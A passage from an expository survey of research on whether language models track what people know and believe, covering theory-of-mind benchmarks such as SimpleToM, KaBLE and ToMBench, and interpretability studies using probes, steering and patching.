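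The faux pas results also show that yes-or-no questions don't measure how confident a model is. Suppose a model assigns an 80% probability to Xiaofang not having known. This is a useful forecast, with a log loss of only 0.22 nats if she indeed didn't know. But if the model answers that it can't be sure, it gets no credit. A model that always answers "she didn't know" gets full marks, though it would do badly on cases where the speaker was being deliberately unkind.

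### From awareness to action

In the tests described so far, a model could get credit for describing a state of mind without using it to predict anything. *SimpleToM* (Gu and colleagues, 2024) tests these abilities separately. In one story, a can of Pringles has mouldy chips in it, and Mary picks it up in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model has to say whether Mary is aware of the mould, and whether she will pay for the chips or report the problem. After being told that she paid, it has to say whether that was reasonable. Each question has two possible answers.

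| Step | GPT-4o's score |
|---|---|
| Saying whether Mary is aware of the mould | 95.6% |
| Predicting what she will do | 49.5% |
| Judging whether what she did was reasonable | 15.3% |

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, nearly always recognised that a character like Mary was unaware, but predicted her action no better than a coin toss. It did far worse than chance when judging whether her action was reasonable, so it was not guessing. It usually called paying for mouldy chips unreasonable, which would be fair if she had known about the mould. In these judgments it behaved like a facts-only predictor, even though it had shown that it could identify Mary's ignorance.

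GPT-4o could infer a character's mental state from the evidence, but didn't use it to predict the character's action. When Gu and colleagues reminded it of its earlier answer and prompted it to reason about the character's state of mind, its score rose to 93.5% for predicting actions and 94.7% for judging them. The model therefore had what it needed to answer, but didn't use it without prompting. An assistant that has to predict what someone will do next will seldom have a researcher to ask it first what that person knows.

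Mary's story requires very little belief tracking. She does not know about the mould, and shoppers who have noticed nothing wrong normally pay. A predictor that tracked only what Mary knows, and had some experience of supermarkets, would correctly predict that she will pay. A model's failure at the later steps is therefore not evidence that it can attribute knowledge but not belief.

Models can also fail when a character does hold a distinctive view. *OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Jung and colleagues (2024), who labelled what each character perceives in two existing sets of stories and conversations. Models could often identify who had perceived what, but struggled to infer the beliefs that followed. A single "theory of mind" score does not distinguish this failure from GPT-3.5's error with the transparent bag, where the model got the perception itself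 wrong.

### Knowledge and belief in the benchmarks of 2026

Average scores on written tests have risen quickly. Across all the questions that Tong and colleagues assembled, Llama 2 models from 2023 got 45% to 55% right, while the best models of late 2025, such as GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max, got more than 80%. The 22 models tested now average between 90% and 100% on many questions of the kinds used in earlier tests, but they do worse on types of task that were new to such tests.

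The See-Know Task, one of the harder tests, is almost purely about knowledge attribution, and nobody in its sample item is mistaken about anything. Kazuha shows a picture of a maple tree and says that there is treasure under it. Ayaka, Shogun and the reader are watching, while Yoimiya is asleep in the same room. Shogun leaves and Kokomi comes in, and Kazuha then shows a picture of a cherry tree with treasure under it too. The model has to say who has as much information as the reader (Ayaka), who will dig under the maple (Shogun and Ayaka), and who will dig under the cherry (Ayaka and Kokomi).

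GPT-5.1 scored 62% on this task, compared with 96% on questions about why people hide their emotions, which children usually master later. The model had drafted many of the scenes, which people then checked and corrected, and if anything this should have helped it. Tong and colleagues see this result as an example of Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are easy for people are often hard for machines, and vice versa. They suggest that models imitate social understanding from text without the experience of perceiving things.

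A simpler possible explanation for the score is that the instructions told every model to give only a letter, without any reasoning. To answer, a model has to keep track of several people who come, go or sleep through the events, and pick out the right pair. A person might also make mistakes if asked to do this instantly. Testing GPT-5.1 with the same questions about a single character, or allowing it a reasoning trace, would show whether it fails to connect seeing with knowing or only loses track of the people.

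Tong and colleagues' "knowledge" category can't settle the matter either, because it mixes knowledge with belief. In one task, the model chooses how to mention snow in letters to two friends, one in a cold country and one near the equator. This tests whether the model can tell who lacks a piece of information, and the models averaged over 70%. In another task, someone turns a rain stick, which sounds like rain, in front of a blind person and a deaf person, and the model has to say what each thinks is happening. The models averaged about 50% on this task. The expected answer for the blind person is that it's raining, which is a false belief. The two people who independently answered each question of this kind agreed only 71% of the time before revision, so some of the difficulty may come from the questions themselves.

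Agreement between two annotators is the closest thing to a human baseline here. It was about 96% for the false-belief tasks about location and contents. This shows people find these questions clear, but it doesn't measure their accuracy, since two people can agree on an answer that doesn't match the answer key.

Bawatneh and colleagues come closer to measuring knowledge and belief separately, because they score both on the same stories. They took 895 stories from ToMBench, which Chen and colleagues published in 2024, and broke them down into 22,343 statements about the facts of the story or a character's beliefs. For each statement, a model had to say, among other things, whether it was true in the story, false or unresolved, and whether the information was private to one character, shared by some or available to all. The table gives results for the false-belief stories alone, next to scores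 on ToMBench's own questions about them.

| Model | Ordinary questions | Whether the statement is true | Who has the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.4% | 93.5% | 71.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91.8% | 91.7% | 63.1% |
| GPT-5 | Not reported | 89.8% | 58.1% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 89.7% | 91.1% | 55.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 88.7% | 88.9% | 54.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 59.8% | 86.5% | 54.7% |

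An ordinary question asks about one character and one object, so a model can answer it correctly even if it is wrong about what the other characters know. Models that answer about nine in ten of these questions correctly are right much less often about which characters know what. Bawatneh and colleagues also found cases in which a model answered every ordinary question about a story correctly but credited a character with knowing about an event that happened while she was away.

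The gap between the last two columns is hard to interpret because some labels are more common than others. Across all the stories, always giving the most common label would score 79% on truth, where that label is "true", and 50% on access to information. The best model beats these scores by about 8 points on truth and about 25 on access. When every label counts equally, however common it is, the best scores are 76% for truth and 70% for access. Access is still harder by this measure, but the gap is much smaller.

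Overall accuracy on truth labels also hides how models do on false beliefs, because fewer than 4% of the statements are false. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly labelled 86% of the false statements, compared with 61% for GPT-5 and 25% for Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest Llama model tested.

The labels also make the scores harder to interpret. By the researchers' rules, a character's unspoken belief is "private" even if it is about an event that everyone saw. A model that labels it "public" may have correctly identified who saw the event but misapplied the rule. The reference labels came from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had agreed with human labels 94% of the time on a trial set of 21 stories. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score of 72% therefore measures its agreement with another model's application of the rule, and doesn't mean that it is wrong about who knows what in 28% of cases.

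ToMBench allows a rough comparison between models and people on the ordinary questions. According to Keller and Eisenmann, GPT-4 scored about ten points below people on every task when the benchmark was new. Later models have scored higher, but they may have trained on the questions. Neither of the 2026 benchmarks includes a model released in 2026, so their figures describe the state of the art no later than the end of 2025.

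### Performance and competence

In *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) argue that researchers disagree about whether models have theory of mind partly because some test whether a model behaves as people do, while others test whether it uses the same kind of computation. A model that gives human answers by matching patterns satisfies only the first group, and more questions of the same sort will not resolve the disagreement.

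They also argue that many tests don't measure theory of mind cleanly. Psychologists distinguish competence, what someone is able to do, from performance, what that person does on a given occasion. A child may fail the Sally–Anne task by losing track of the story. Similarly, a model might fail because the answer format is unfamiliar, the list of names is long, or it doesn't know enough about plastic bags. A model can also use a shortcut to do better than its understanding would allow.

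This criticism also applies to Ullman's altered items, since the one with the transparent bag requires some knowledge of materials as well as of minds. Pi and colleagues' reply depends on this point, as does Strachan and colleagues' change to the faux pas question. In both cases, removing a demand that had little to do with mental states improved the models' answers. But if researchers remove such demands only after models fail, and never check whether successes came from shortcuts, they will find more and more competence regardless of what the models can do.

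Bawatneh and colleagues ask models for statements of each character's beliefs, in one attempt to examine what lies behind an answer. But listing every character's beliefs in a fixed format is itself demanding. Qwen3 8B, one of the smaller models, gave unusable output about 14% of the time when labelling statements. Gemma 3 27B came second of nine models at extracting beliefs from stories and last at answering questions about them, so it is hard to treat either score as a measure of one underlying ability. The extraction scores also depend heavily on which model judges them, and rose by 14 to 19 points when Llama 3.3 70B replaced GPT-5 as the judge. A model also may not have used the beliefs it lists on request when it answered the original question.

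*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses economic games instead of stories and infers strategies from repeated choices. In one game, GPT-5's winnings did not differ significantly from people's. The games make models act on their expectations, but similar choices can still come from different computations.

Others question whether the human form of theory of mind is the right standard for models. Keller and Eisenmann cite van der Meulen and colleagues (2025), who argue that theory of mind varies even among people, so we should expect it to look different in a language model. Keller and Eisenmann also reject the argument that models can only be memorising because they are trained to predict the next word, since a simple objective can produce complicated abilities. This is a fair reply to a general dismissal, but it doesn't explain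 why a model should fail to track what Sam knows when the bag becomes transparent. "A different form of theory of mind" would be an empty description unless someone could predict which test items a model with that form would fail.

When a model is used to predict agents, it matters less whether it computes the way humans do than whether its predictions match behaviour in new situations. A model that used an unusual method but passed every variation of Sam's story would predict well. The method still matters because it determines where the model will make errors. For example, a model that relies on the bag's label and one that tracks Sam's beliefs give the same answers when the bag is opaque, but different answers when it is transparent and Sam can see what is inside.

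### From test scores to forecasts

A high score on a varied test is good evidence that a model can answer similar questions about short stories when the text gives the relevant facts and the question points to the right character. Outside such tests, an observer often has to notice for itself that a colleague missed a message, and realise that this matters. The SimpleToM results show that models can fail badly at that second step even when the story is only two sentences long. The answer key also assumes that characters act sensibly on what they believe, whereas real partners forget things, guess, and hear news that the observer hasn't heard.

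An average score can also hide the kind of error that matters most. If half the items in a test are about characters who know the facts and half are about characters with false beliefs, two models can both score 90% while making different errors. One might get all of the knowledge items right but only 80% of the false-belief items. The other might get all of the false-belief items right but only 80% of the knowledge items, because it tends to attribute false beliefs to characters who know the facts.

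Suppose the two models have to predict partners who are up to date nine times out of ten. If their error rates stay the same, the model that is good at knowledge items will be right 98% of the time, and the one that is good at false-belief items 82%. If partners are out of date nine times out of ten, the figures reverse. Choosing between the models therefore requires their scores on each kind of item and an estimate of how often partners miss changes. A test made up only of false-belief stories would favour the model that too readily assumes partners are mistaken, although most groups of people or programs that share their information would be better off with the other one.

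## How language models handle the words know and believe

A reader of Maxi's story has to infer what Maxi believes from what he saw. In conversation, people often say outright what they or others know or believe, so the listener has much less to infer. But the listener still has to draw different conclusions from "know" than from "believe".

### What the verbs tell a listener

If Tom says "Ana knows that the meeting is on Friday", a listener who trusts him learns that the meeting is on Friday and that Ana will probably turn up then. If he says "Ana believes that the meeting is on Friday", the listener can still predict when Ana will turn up, but should check that the meeting is on Friday before relying on it. "Believes" can also suggest that Ana is wrong. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026), a study of 41 open-weight models (models whose developers publish the trained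 parameters), found that the verb "thinks" makes both people and models more likely to infer a false belief.

When Tom talks about what Ana believes, his own view may differ from hers, but when he says "I believe that the meeting is on Friday", he is giving only his own view, and "I believe" mainly signals that he isn't certain. The natural reply is therefore about the meeting ("No, it's on Thursday"), although the listener has also learned that Tom believes it is on Friday, which is true whatever day the meeting is. If Tom says "I know" instead, he shows that he is sure, but he may still be wrong, in which case the listener should conclude that he only believes it.

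Even a plain statement reveals a belief. The philosopher G. E. Moore pointed out in 1942 that it is absurd to say "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", although both halves could be true. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, explain that anyone who asserts something presents themselves as believing it. The absurdity disappears in the third person, since Tom can sensibly say "It is raining, but Ana doesn't believe that it is".

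### The KaBLE benchmark

*Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) tests whether language models can distinguish between belief, knowledge and fact. Its benchmark, KaBLE, starts from 1,000 sentences on ten subjects, including history, mathematics and medicine. Half are true, and half are copies with a detail changed to make them false. The researchers put each sentence into 13 question templates, making 13,000 questions, and offered the answers "yes", "no" and "undeterminable". The study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025, with results for 24 models.

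The table fills the main templates with a false claim.

| What the item tests | Item | Accepted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Verifying a fact | Is it true that people use only 10% of their brains? | No, or undeterminable |
| Confirming the user's belief | I believe that people use only 10% of their brains. Do I believe that people use only 10% of their brains? | Yes |
| Confirming someone else's belief | Mary believes that people use only 10% of their brains. Does Mary believe that people use only 10% of their brains? | Yes |
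| Handling a claim to know a falsehood | I know that people use only 10% of their brains. Is it true that people use only 10% of their brains? | None set |
| Nested knowledge | James knows that Mary knows that people use only 10% of their brains. Is it true that people use only 10% of their brains? | None set |

The questions about belief can be answered from their first sentence, which states what the user believes. Dolan (2025) reports in *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth* that GPT-4o confirmed users held the belief they stated in 98.2% of cases when it was true, but in only 64.4% when it was false. DeepSeek R1, which writes a reasoning trace before it answers, fell from over 90% to 14.4%.

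The models recognized false beliefs much more reliably when the believer was someone other than the user. According to Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), models released since GPT-4o came out in May 2024 were on average 34.3 percentage points less accurate on false beliefs than on true ones when the belief was the user's, but only 1.6 points less accurate when it was someone else's. For older models, the gaps were 38.6 and 15.5 points. The newer models correctly confirmed that James or Mary held a false belief 95% of the time, compared with 62.6% for the user.

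Small changes in wording also mattered. When users stated a false belief, Llama 3.3 70B correctly confirmed that they held it 94.2% of the time, but its score fell to 63.6% when the question was "Do I *really* believe" the claim. Both "yes" and "undeterminable" counted as correct answers to that question, so the model's errors must mostly have been telling users that they did not believe what they had just said they believed.

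### Can anyone know a falsehood?

KaBLE's evidence on factivity, the rule that only truths can be known, is weaker than its evidence on belief. When someone claims to know something false, a model could accept the claim and conclude that the statement is true, or reject the statement and conclude that nobody knows it. Both answers are consistent with factivity, which is presumably why the researchers set no right answer.

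Suzgun and colleagues report that models verified 92.1% of true statements when "I know" came first and 85.7% without such a cue. This gap could mean that the models understand "know" and trust the speaker, or only that they have learned that "I know" often comes before something true. Comparing how often a model accepts the same falsehood with and without "I know" would be more informative.

The models' explanations therefore matter more here. Dolan reports that when someone claimed to know something false, the models rarely pointed out the contradiction, which is that nobody can know a falsehood. They usually tried to check the statement or just rejected it.

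Nested knowledge requires a listener to apply factivity, the rule that knowledge implies truth, twice. If James knows that Mary knows a fact, then Mary knows it, and so it is true. Some models, including Gemini 2 Flash, did well on these questions, while others struggled. But even models that answered correctly sometimes cited this rule and at other times dismissed what James and Mary knew as irrelevant. A model that applied the rule would have no reason to change its explanation between questions.

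### Later results

Newer models have since replaced all those named in the study, including OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In June 2026, the benchmark's public leaderboard still described only the same 24 models. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase*, ran the first-person belief questions again on ten open-weight models. They tested "believe" and 17 other expressions, and also tried adding an instruction not to check facts. The table gives the percentage of beliefs that each model confirmed when the verb was "believe".

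| Model | True beliefs | False beliefs | False beliefs, told not to check facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 97 | 100 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99 | 91 | 100 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 96 | 79 | 97 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 | 93 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86 | 51 | 92 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 41 | 25 | 66 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 99 | 85 | 100 |
| Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B | 94 | 33 | 96 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 92 | 35 | 87 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 85 | 28 | 90 |

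Llama 3.3 70B scored almost the same as in the original study. Qwen is the newest of the three model families, yet three of its four models did worse on false beliefs than the smallest Gemma model, so the problem does not simply go away as models improve. Nguyen and Salim did not test the strongest closed models, which may behave differently.

### No concept of belief, or a habit of correcting?

A model that answers "no" when the user believes something false may be unable to separate the user's beliefs from the truth, or it may be able to but have learned to correct users whenever they say something false. Dolan favours the second explanation and traces the failures to training that puts factual accuracy and helpfulness first.

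The third-person questions help to separate these two explanations. A model that cannot tell belief from fact should have as much trouble with Mary's false beliefs as with the user's, while a habit of correcting users should matter mainly when the user is wrong. The newer models fit the second pattern. The older models' larger drop on third-person questions suggests that they also had a more general difficulty.

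KaBLE's third-person scores don't show that a model has a concept of belief, because the right answer to every belief question is "yes". Even in the items where James believes something and Mary doesn't, the question is about the one who does. A model that agreed with everything, or noticed only that the question repeated the statement, would score 100%. Story-based tests give better evidence, since the model has to infer the belief.

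Nguyen and Salim's instruction tests this more directly. It reminded models to answer the question about the user's stated belief rather than check facts. Across "believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain", the reminder raised average accuracy on false beliefs from 48.3% to 80.7%, while an instruction that required fact-checking lowered accuracy to 37.2%. A one-sentence reminder is unlikely to teach a model a distinction it lacks, so most of these models could evidently answer the question once they interpreted it as being about the user.

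The instruction might also have made the models more likely to answer "yes" to any question. Nguyen and Salim moved "yes" to different positions in the list of options, which rules out a preference for the first option but not a preference for the word "yes". They suggest asking questions such as "I believe X. Do I not believe X?", where "yes" would be wrong, but leave this for later work.

Another of their experiments partly addresses the worry. They reduced Llama 3.1 8B's attention to the claim, or how heavily it drew on those words when answering. The model then confirmed 71% of false beliefs instead of 59%, while its accuracy at recognising false claims fell only from 83% to 80%. If it had become more agreeable generally, that accuracy should have fallen much further. However, the same change made little difference to most of the other models and made Llama 3.2 3B slightly worse.

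The results for other verbs are, if anything, stronger evidence that models check facts when they should be reporting beliefs. When users said "I seriously doubt that" something, models confirmed the doubt more often if the claim was false (69.1%) than if it was true (54.4%). This reverses the usual pattern. We would expect that if the models were judging whether the user was right, because it is right to doubt a false claim. When told not to check facts, the models did about equally well on true and false claims.

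"I vaguely remember" produced the largest gap in the usual direction, with accuracy 50 points lower for false claims. On most accounts "remember", like "know", is factive: a user can't remember something that never happened, so "no" is a defensible answer when the claim is false. This gap therefore shouldn't count as a failure to recognise belief in the way the gap for "believe" does.

The models' written reasoning fits this account too. Another model classified 9,000 samples of this reasoning and labeled 42.9% as containing explicit fact-checking. On false claims, answers were right 25.1% of the time after fact-checking and 75.8% of the time without it. In one sample, a user supposed that Pope Urban III had called the First Crusade to recover the Holy Land from Buddhist rule. Gemma 3 12B began, "The question asks if the statement within it is true," then listed the historical errors and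 answered "no".

Nguyen and Salim call this task confusion. Training models to correct people may not be the cause, because "Do I believe that?" is a strange question to ask straight after saying that one does. A cooperative listener might well assume that the speaker meant to ask whether the belief was right. But Gemma 3 27B scored 97% on the same question and Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B scored 33%, so differences between the models matter too. Researchers could test whether training to be helpful and accurate is responsible by comparing the same model before and after that training, but Nguyen and Salim tested only models that had already been through it.

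### A rule about sentences

Even a model that uses "believe" correctly may not be tracking what the speaker believes. Zheng and colleagues tested 12 recent models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, on sentences like Moore's. With one exception, the models ranked these sentences as people do, as less sensible than ordinary sentences but more sensible than outright contradictions. They also responded to context, so they had not just memorised that sentences of this form are bad. When a character called Robin read "The side gate is closed" from a worksheet and added "but I don't believe that", acceptance rose by 53 points in models that reasoned first and by 40 in those that didn't.

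Zheng and colleagues then asked the models what Robin would say in various situations and, separately, which situations she might be in, given what she said. The two sets of answers did not match. When Robin had evidence that something was true but didn't believe it, the models answered that she would only deny it. Yet when she said that it was true but that she didn't believe it, they answered that she might be in that same situation. The Qwen models and Haiku mentioned Moore by name in more than 89% of their reasoning traces. They seem to have recalled a rule about a famous kind of sentence instead of working out what would lead someone to say it.

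### What the user will do next

James Zou, senior author of the KaBLE study, points out in Dolan's article that a tutor has to know what a student believes. Suppose a student tells an AI tutor, "I believe that 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5." He has added the top numbers and then the bottom ones. If the tutor replaces his belief with the fact that the answer is 5/6, it will predict that he answers 7/12 when he next adds 1/3 and 1/4, but he will probably write 2/7. A tutor that recorded only that he doesn't know how to add fractions would predict a mistake but not which one.

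The example also suggests that asking the model what the student will write is a better test than "Do I believe that?", because the question is natural and can't be answered with "yes". A model that habitually corrects people but keeps track of their beliefs should still predict 2/7, perhaps after explaining how to add fractions. A model that can't separate the student's view from the facts should predict 7/12.

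In Science Media Centre Spain's *The language models used by tools such as ChatGPT fail to identify*, Carlos Carrasco-Farré of Toulouse Business School recommends that a system first register what the user believes and then, if appropriate, check the facts. The tutor needs its record of the student's belief even after correcting him. If he skims or misunderstands the explanation, he will still write 2/7, and a tutor that now treats him as knowing the rule won't be able to explain the mistake.

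## How language models keep track of beliefs internally

A tutoring program's answers are only indirect evidence that it tracks a student's mistaken rule for adding fractions separately from the correct one. Researchers with access to a model's parameters can also examine and change the numbers it computes while producing an answer.

### Probes and interventions

A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, it computes lists of numbers called activations and revises them in a series of steps called layers. Components called attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. After the last layer, the activations at the final token determine which word the model is likely to produce next.

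A linear probe tests whether the activations contain a particular piece of information. The researcher runs many stories through the model, records the activations x at a chosen place, and gives each story a label y, for example 1 if Maxi believes the chocolate is in the cupboard and 0 if he doesn't. She then fits weights w and a constant b in the formula

P(y = 1 | x) = σ(w · x + b)

where σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the formula also predicts the labels of stories she didn't use to fit it, a simple weighted sum of the activations is enough to read off what Maxi believes.

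Being able to read information from a model's activations doesn't show that the model uses it. To test whether it does, a researcher can change the activations while the model is working and see whether its answer changes. She can push them in a chosen direction (steering) or replace them with activations from a different story (patching).

### Two views of a milk pitcher

*Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) used both methods. In one of its stories, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version but not in the other. The researchers followed each version with a statement that the pitcher contains oat milk or that it contains almond milk. They gave the text to Mistral-7B, a model with about seven billion parameters, and recorded the activations of every attention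 head at the last token.

One set of probes predicted whether the statement was true, and another predicted whether Noor believed it. Probes for truth were accurate on many attention heads. Probes for Noor's belief did no better than chance on most heads, but were more than 80% accurate on a group of heads in the middle layers.

That figure suggests the best heads hold more than a record of what Noor knows. If a head recorded separately whether the statement was true and whether Noor saw the swap, a weighted sum of those two records could get her view right in at most three of the four cases, or 75%. The best heads therefore seem to have already combined the two. But with only two kinds of milk, a head could do this by reversing the facts whenever Noor misses the swap. A third kind of milk would make the test harder, as a third box does in the key scene.

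The researchers then steered the best-performing heads in Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B. The table gives the percentage of questions about the character's belief that each model answered correctly. "Both" means the model answered correctly for both versions of the same story.

| Model and direction of steering | True belief | False belief | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, no steering | 95 | 33 | 31 |
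| Mistral-7B, random direction | 97 | 33 | 32 |
| Mistral-7B, towards "true for the character" | 96 | 30 | 29 |
| Mistral-7B, away from "true in fact" | 84 | 49 | 41 |
| Mistral-7B, towards "true for the character but not in fact" | 85 | 66 | 58 |
| DeepSeek-7B, no steering | 73 | 47 | 37 |
| DeepSeek-7B, towards "true for the character but not in fact" | 63 | 74 | 38 |

The direction that worked best marks a false belief, so steering along it might just make a model more likely to answer as if people are mistaken. DeepSeek's results are consistent with this, since it got both versions right about as often as before. Mistral's are harder to explain this way, because it gained 33 points on false beliefs and lost only 10 on true ones. Its activations must have distinguished the two versions, even though it usually answered with the facts without steering.

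The same direction also raised Mistral's accuracy at predicting what characters with false beliefs would do, from 30% to 40%, so the information can affect predictions of action. The overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports evidence that belief representations are more reliable in larger models and in models trained to follow instructions.

### The lookback mechanism

Probes can show that a model has information about a character's view, but not how it got there. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced the steps in Llama 3 70B. In one of their stories, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer and Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The question is what Bob believes the bottle contains. The instructions tell the model to answer "unknown" if a character has no belief about a container. The model seems to work as follows:

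1. It gives each character, object and drink an ordering ID, which records whether it came first or second of its kind. Bob, the bottle and the beer are all first.
2. It copies the IDs of Bob and the bottle to the token "beer", next to the beer's own ID. This binds the three together.
3. When the question mentions Bob and the bottle, it copies their IDs to the final token. Attention heads there find the earlier token with matching IDs and retrieve the ID of the drink, in this case "first drink".
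4. It uses that ID to find the token "beer" and retrieve the word itself.

Prakash and colleagues call each retrieval a lookback. It works like a cloakroom, where one copy of a number stays with the coat and the owner takes the other. The question comes after the story, so the model first labels the details it may need and retrieves them later.

The best evidence for the IDs comes from a patching experiment. In the original story, the first drink was beer and the second was coffee, and the right answer was coffee. Another story used new drinks and put the characters in the opposite order, and its right answer was tea, the first drink. When the researchers copied the final token's activations from this story into the original after layer 56, the model answered "tea". When they copied them between layers 34 and 52, it answered "beer", which was wrong for both stories. At that depth, the activations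 evidently represented "the first drink" rather than a particular drink.

Other stories stated who could see whom, for example that Bob could observe Carla's actions but she couldn't observe his. Here the model appears to create another ID at the sentence about visibility, keep one copy there and send another to the tokens that follow. Between layers 24 and 31, it matches the two copies and retrieves information about Carla, probably her ordering ID. When asked what Bob believes is in the cup, the model can then find the drink that Carla poured, so its answer changes from "unknown" to "coffee".

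The researchers tested this by taking activations from a story in which the character could see and patching them into one in which he couldn't. Patching only the visibility sentence worked in layers 10 to 23, and patching only the later tokens worked after layer 31. In between, they had to patch both, as we would expect if the model was matching two copies of an ID.

Llama 3 70B answered 95% of questions correctly in stories without visibility sentences and 92% in stories with them. Llama 3.1 8B answered 72% and 31% correctly. The researchers found the same mechanism in Qwen 2.5 14B and Llama 3.1 405B, but they studied only questions that the models had answered correctly, so their findings explain little about why models make mistakes. When they added a third character, object and drink, none of the three models consistently solved the stories with visibility sentences.

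Despite the paper's title, nobody in these main stories has a false belief. Each container is filled once, and a character either has access to its contents or doesn't. A knowledge-only predictor could therefore answer every question by giving the contents for any character with access and "unknown" otherwise. Prakash and colleagues found signs of the same lookbacks in stories with false beliefs, including the one about Noor, but they call this evidence preliminary. The parts of the activations that held the IDs also differed between the two sets of stories.

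### Separating a belief from the facts

In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) studied cases where a person's belief conflicts with reality. They had models with 7 and 14 billion parameters read texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red," and then complete a sentence about either Anna's belief or the cup's actual color.

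The patching experiments identified two parts of the activations with different functions. One, called a value slot, holds a colour. A slot fitted to control answers about beliefs also controlled answers about reality, about nine tenths as strongly, so the slot itself doesn't mark a colour as believed or real. The other part, called a router, sits at the end of the question and selects which colour the model gives.

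To check that the router didn't simply carry a colour, the researchers copied it from a text about a different object in a different colour. The answer switched between blue and red, the two colours the original text gave for Anna's cup, and never changed to the other text's colour. The researchers also removed the router without replacing it. In OLMo 2 7B, accuracy on questions about beliefs fell from 96% to zero, so the model was using the router for its ordinary answers.

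The experiment also shows how a probe can mislead. In Qwen 2.5 7B, a linear probe at the colour word identified with perfect accuracy whether the colour came from the clause about Anna's belief or the clause about reality. But the slot that controlled the answer at that word did not select between the two clauses. A researcher who used only the probe might have concluded that the model made the distinction there.

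A model represents a belief in largely the same internal slot whether the text states it or the model has to infer it from what someone saw, but it fills the slot by a different process in each case. Changing which of two painters an observer had watched changed the inferred belief in 99% of cases in Qwen 2.5 7B. Adding a sentence about who saw what left a stated belief unchanged. This supports treating the KaBLE questions, which state the user's belief, as a separate test from stories like Maxi's, where the model has to infer it.

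It is less clear how large a model has to be. Steele and colleagues found that, between 3 and 7 billion parameters, models began to reliably infer what someone believes from what that person saw. But *Mechanist* (2026) reports attention heads that handle stated beliefs in Pythia-1B, which has only about one billion parameters, and tracks how those heads form during training. The two results are compatible if stated beliefs are easier to handle than beliefs the model has to infer.

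Probing, steering and patching require access to a model's activations, so these researchers used models with public parameters. Even Llama 3.1 405B dates from 2024, and it answered without first writing a reasoning trace. A newer model that writes "Maxi did not see the move" in its trace can reread that sentence later, so it may rely less on the mechanisms described here.

### Would knowledge look different?

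These studies compare a character's view with the facts, or having access to the facts with lacking it. *Mechanist* uses the term "world knowledge" for facts that the model learned in training, not for knowledge that it attributes to someone. None of the experiments tests whether a model represents "she knows the key is in A" differently from "she believes the key is in A".

The case in which someone removes the key and puts it back would provide such a test. Whether the partner knows the key is in box A or is right by luck, the key is there and she looks there. If a probe could still distinguish the two cases, the model would be recording more than what she believes and whether it is true. The probe might only be detecting that the key had moved, so the researcher would also need stories in which the partner watches someone remove the key and return it. An intervention would be even more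 convincing if it changed the model's answer to "Does she know where the key is?" without changing its prediction of where she will look.

### Keeping the record outside the model

A separate program can also keep track of each character's view and use the language model only to read and answer. *Minding Language Models' (Lack of) Theory of Mind* (Sclar, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) introduces one called SymbolicToM. It reads a story sentence by sentence and maintains graphs of the facts, of what each character believes, and of what each character thinks each of the others believes. If Alice puts celery in a basket and leaves, and Bob then moves it to a box, the program updates the graphs of everyone in the room, but Alice's graph still has the celery in the basket because she didn't see the move.

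When someone asks where Alice will look, the program gives the model only the sentences in Alice's graph and the question "Where is the celery?" The model can then answer by treating the text as fact, because the text contains only what Alice believes.

On ToMi, a set of stories like Maxi's, the program raised GPT-4's accuracy on false-belief questions from 73% to 94%. On questions about what one character thinks another falsely believes, accuracy rose from 64% to 89%. Sclar and colleagues also trained a version of GPT-3 on ToMi, and it answered 98.5% of the questions correctly. But when they rearranged the events into three new kinds of story, its accuracy was only 32% to 68%, while GPT-4 with the program scored 100% on all three.

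The tracker depends on assumptions that suit these stories. It requires events to be in chronological order and treats everyone in a place as a witness to everything there, which is reasonable for a small space like a kitchen but not for a whole country. Unusual wording causes errors in the graphs. The number of graphs also grows quickly with each level of belief. Five characters need 25 graphs for two levels and 125 for three.

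Sclar and colleagues argued that models would not acquire theory of mind just by getting larger. This now looks too strong for simple stories, since later models can keep a character's view separate from the facts without an external tracker. A tracker still has an advantage, because a person can inspect its graphs and see where an error began.

### Who saw it, and what they believe

In *Perceptions to Beliefs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2024) tested separately how well models infer who perceives an event and what those people then believe. In one ToMi story, Lucas sees boots in a cupboard and leaves the room, and Ella moves them to the pantry. In one task, the model had to list who perceived what each sentence described. In the other, the researchers gave it the correct list and asked where Lucas would look for the boots. The table shows the percentage scores on both tasks for false-belief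 stories, along with accuracy when models had only the story.

| Model | Who perceived each sentence | Belief, given the correct list | Belief, from the story alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.5 | 86.3 | 90.4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 95.0 | 72.3 | 78.0 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 79.8 | 72.4 | 29.0 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 91.7 | 60.7 | 59.7 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 58.5 | 43.2 | 23.7 |
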